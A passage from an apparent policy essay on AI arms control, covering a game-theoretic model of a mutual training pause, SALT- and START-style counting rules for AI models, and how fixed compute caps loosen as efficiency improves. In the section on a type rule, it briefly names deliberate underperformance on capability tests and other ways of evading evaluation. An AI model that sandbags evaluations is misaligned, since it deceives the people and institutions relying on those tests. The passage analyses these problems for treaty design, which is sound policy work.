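Monitoring also costs money, and in the example each country pays 27m for monitoring at level m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for a level above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. At that level, the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

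| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of pausing after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

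If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. From then on, a cheater could no longer catch up before the planned restart at the end of Gan's 36-month pause, so the game stops applying without cooperation having broken down. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement can start.

#### How far to trust the dates

Gan says the values are illustrative. The model assumes that every finding is true and public, that a cheater cannot stop and hide again, and that the leader can restart at once. If the leader cheats, the follower always has 12 months to respond. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, even though the original leader still reaches the most advanced level first in Gan's simulation.

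How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the inputs. It holds only to month 10.9 if the leader takes two months to restart, or if computing power doubles every three months. If both sides also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation lasts to month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. In that case, the two could never begin cooperating at the standard monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost.

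The model's most awkward result is that cooperation can fail when racing is too dangerous. In the game, racing carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. The figure is 80 percent in the scenario behind the model, and at that level cooperation holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart a race that would probably end in disaster, so its threat to restart the race isn't credible.

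Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, not the harm from exposing secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman raise. One could add that harm to the monitoring cost in the model. If it were as large for each country as the expense of the inspectors, the monitoring cost would double, and in Gan's example that rules out an agreement from the start.

The clock also depends on what the treaty limits. It runs because research capacity grows, so in Gan's equations a treaty that froze computing power along with training would stop it, provided better software did not replace new chips as the source of growth. A limit on hacking could have a far shorter window than any in the table, because a country cheating on a limit on running copies can start more of them within minutes, while one cheating on a pause needs months to train something better.

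### Three old rules in new form

None of these drafts directly uses the counting rules of SALT or START. The following are hypothetical AI versions of the type rule, attribution and the discount.

#### A type rule for models

An agreement could count every copy of a model against a limit once any version of it has passed an agreed hacking test, in any scaffold. Any model made by training it further would count too. Like SALT II's rule, this one would require only one demonstration, so nobody would have to prove that a model is harmless, and the owner would gain nothing by submitting a weaker version later.

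The easiest way round it is to keep the demonstration secret, because a model, unlike a missile, can pass its test indoors.

An owner could also dispute whether a new model descends from a listed one. If a developer trains a new model on a listed model's answers, the new model may gain much of the listed model's skill without containing any of its files. Or the owner could divide a job among several models that would each fail the test alone. Harack and colleagues list both problems, along with deliberate underperformance, as open challenges in evaluating models. The treaty would need to define a new model, as SALT II had to define a new missile, but a model has no length or launch weight to measure.

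Somebody would also have to decide whether a model had passed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a body with clear authority to make that decision. The United States has begun a classified process for evaluating cyber capability, but it is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to run it.

#### Attribution by compute

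START I gave new missiles a minimum number of warheads based on throw-weight, however few their owner had tested. A similar rule for AI could give each model a minimum number of points based on its training compute, whatever it scored on a test:

points = (training operations ÷ 10²⁴) × 3ⁿ

Here n is the number of years after the treaty was signed that the model was trained. The 3 reflects an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold a year. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations would count as 4 points if it was trained at signature and 36 if it was trained two years later.

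This removes the incentive to fail a test on purpose. But it leaves open the usual ways around a compute count, such as training on a larger model's answers, running the model for longer, or further training that takes little compute. Koopmanschap and Barten's table lists a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training in Scher and colleagues' draft.

The rule would also overcount badly, because a model for translating documents would get as many points as a model for breaking into banks. START overcounted too, but a state could remove an empty silo from its total by blowing it up. To remove a model from its total, an AI developer would have to prove that it had deleted every copy.

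The two sides would also argue about the 3. If one of them preferred 13, it would count the model trained two years after signature as 676 points instead of 36, a much larger difference than the one that divided Admiral Jones and the General Board.

START's formula used weights that inspectors and radar operators could check. Fujimoto and Benz give another example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked alike from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a model works inside, but not well enough to persuade all the experts, let alone a rival government.

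#### A discount for defence

Arms control rules counted bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could because both sides accepted they were poor weapons for a surprise attack. A treaty might similarly count AI systems at a lower rate if their owners used them to find and fix flaws in their own software.

However, the search for software flaws is the same whether the purpose is attack or defense. Dodge and Hochberg recall that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system, and that the company let selected defenders use the model first. An attacker would have started with the same list. Whether the work is defensive depends on what the owner does next, whereas a bomber is slow whatever its owner intends.

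States have sometimes agreed on rules about a weapon's purpose. Lamberth and Scharre point to the ban on lasers designed to blind people, which sets no limit on a laser's power and has held so far. But they find that arms control tends to work for weapons that are not especially valuable, and access to a rival's computers is very valuable.

The parties could tie the discount to something visible, such as the share of discovered flaws that a state reports to the software's makers. Suppose a state finds 100 flaws, declares 90 and reports all 90 to the makers. Its record appears perfect, but it has kept the ten best flaws for itself. Other states can't tell, because only it knows how many it found. This seems similar to the "legal hiding place" that NATO feared when the Soviet Union wanted to exempt aircraft by mission. Of the three rules, the discount seems the easiest to abuse.

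### How fast a fixed limit would loosen

Even if computing power were counted honestly, the capability behind each unit would change over time. SALT II limited part of this change for missiles by capping the number of warheads on each type, so an SS-18 launcher could not represent more than ten, though those warheads could become more accurate. A cap on computing power would lack a similar limit because nobody has found a way to cap how much each operation achieves.

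Suppose that the whole 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given test score carried over to a fixed amount of computing power. The time for the capability under the cap to double would be:

12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 3.2 months

Doubling "capability" here means that the same amount of computing can do twice as much work of a given quality. Test scores would not necessarily double.

Drift would almost certainly be slower, because part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and price competition, which do not help a state whose operations are capped. Developers also reduce the computing needed to run models by using more of it to train small ones, and a treaty might limit that training too. The 3.2-month figure is therefore an upper bound on the speed of drift. The threefold estimate is the better guide for training compute.

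| Yearly improvement | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 9-fold | 243-fold |
| 5-fold | 5.2 months | 25-fold | 3,125-fold |
| 13-fold (upper bound) | 3.2 months | 169-fold | about 371,000-fold |

Plan A's pause lasts five years. The last figure is not a forecast, since such a trend could slow long before then.

Even the slowest rate, threefold a year, is enough to undermine Scher and colleagues' thresholds. After about 4.2 years, a training run of 10²² operations could achieve what took 10²⁴ when the agreement was signed, so developers could match the results of forbidden runs with runs too small to need approval. They would also need less space. A task that needs 10,000 chips today would need 100 after the same period, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling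 on the outside.

Scher and colleagues foresee this, so they would also restrict research into better training methods. They think the restriction is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Even so, a single invention can upset the schedule. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once.

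### Parity or a ceiling

How much this drift matters depends on the treaty's purpose. If two states want parity, they care about the ratio between them. If each starts with 100 units of capability and improves 13-fold in a year, both end up with 1,300 and are still equal. The Cold War treaties tolerated a lot of this kind of change, as both sides replaced old missiles with better ones under the same limits.

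Parity requires both states to improve at the same rate. If one improves 13-fold a year and the other fivefold, the first will be 2.6 times as strong after one year and nearly seven times as strong after two, with the same number of chips. Open models and borrowed ideas would narrow the gap, and in Gan's model they account for most of the follower's catching up. But each government would have to guess how far ahead the other's secret methods were.

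Shared drift in capability can also be dangerous when the ratio between the two sides stays even. Two states that can each disable the other's power grid are equal, but each may be tempted to strike first. Nitze had the same fear about missiles that could destroy silos. A balance between the United States and China also would not protect a hospital from criminals using a downloaded AI model.

Any drift undermines a treaty that sets an absolute ceiling. Baker's example, Scher and colleagues' draft and Plan A's pause all set ceilings, because each is meant to keep AI below a level that would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Crossing that level would be dangerous even if both sides did it together. The parties would have to lower the permitted amount of computing power every year just to keep capability constant. If the limit fell threefold each year, it would drop from 10²⁴ operations to about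 10²³ in two years and to 4 × 10²¹ in five. Each cut would further restrict states that had complied with the last one, and violators would become harder to detect as the limit shrank.
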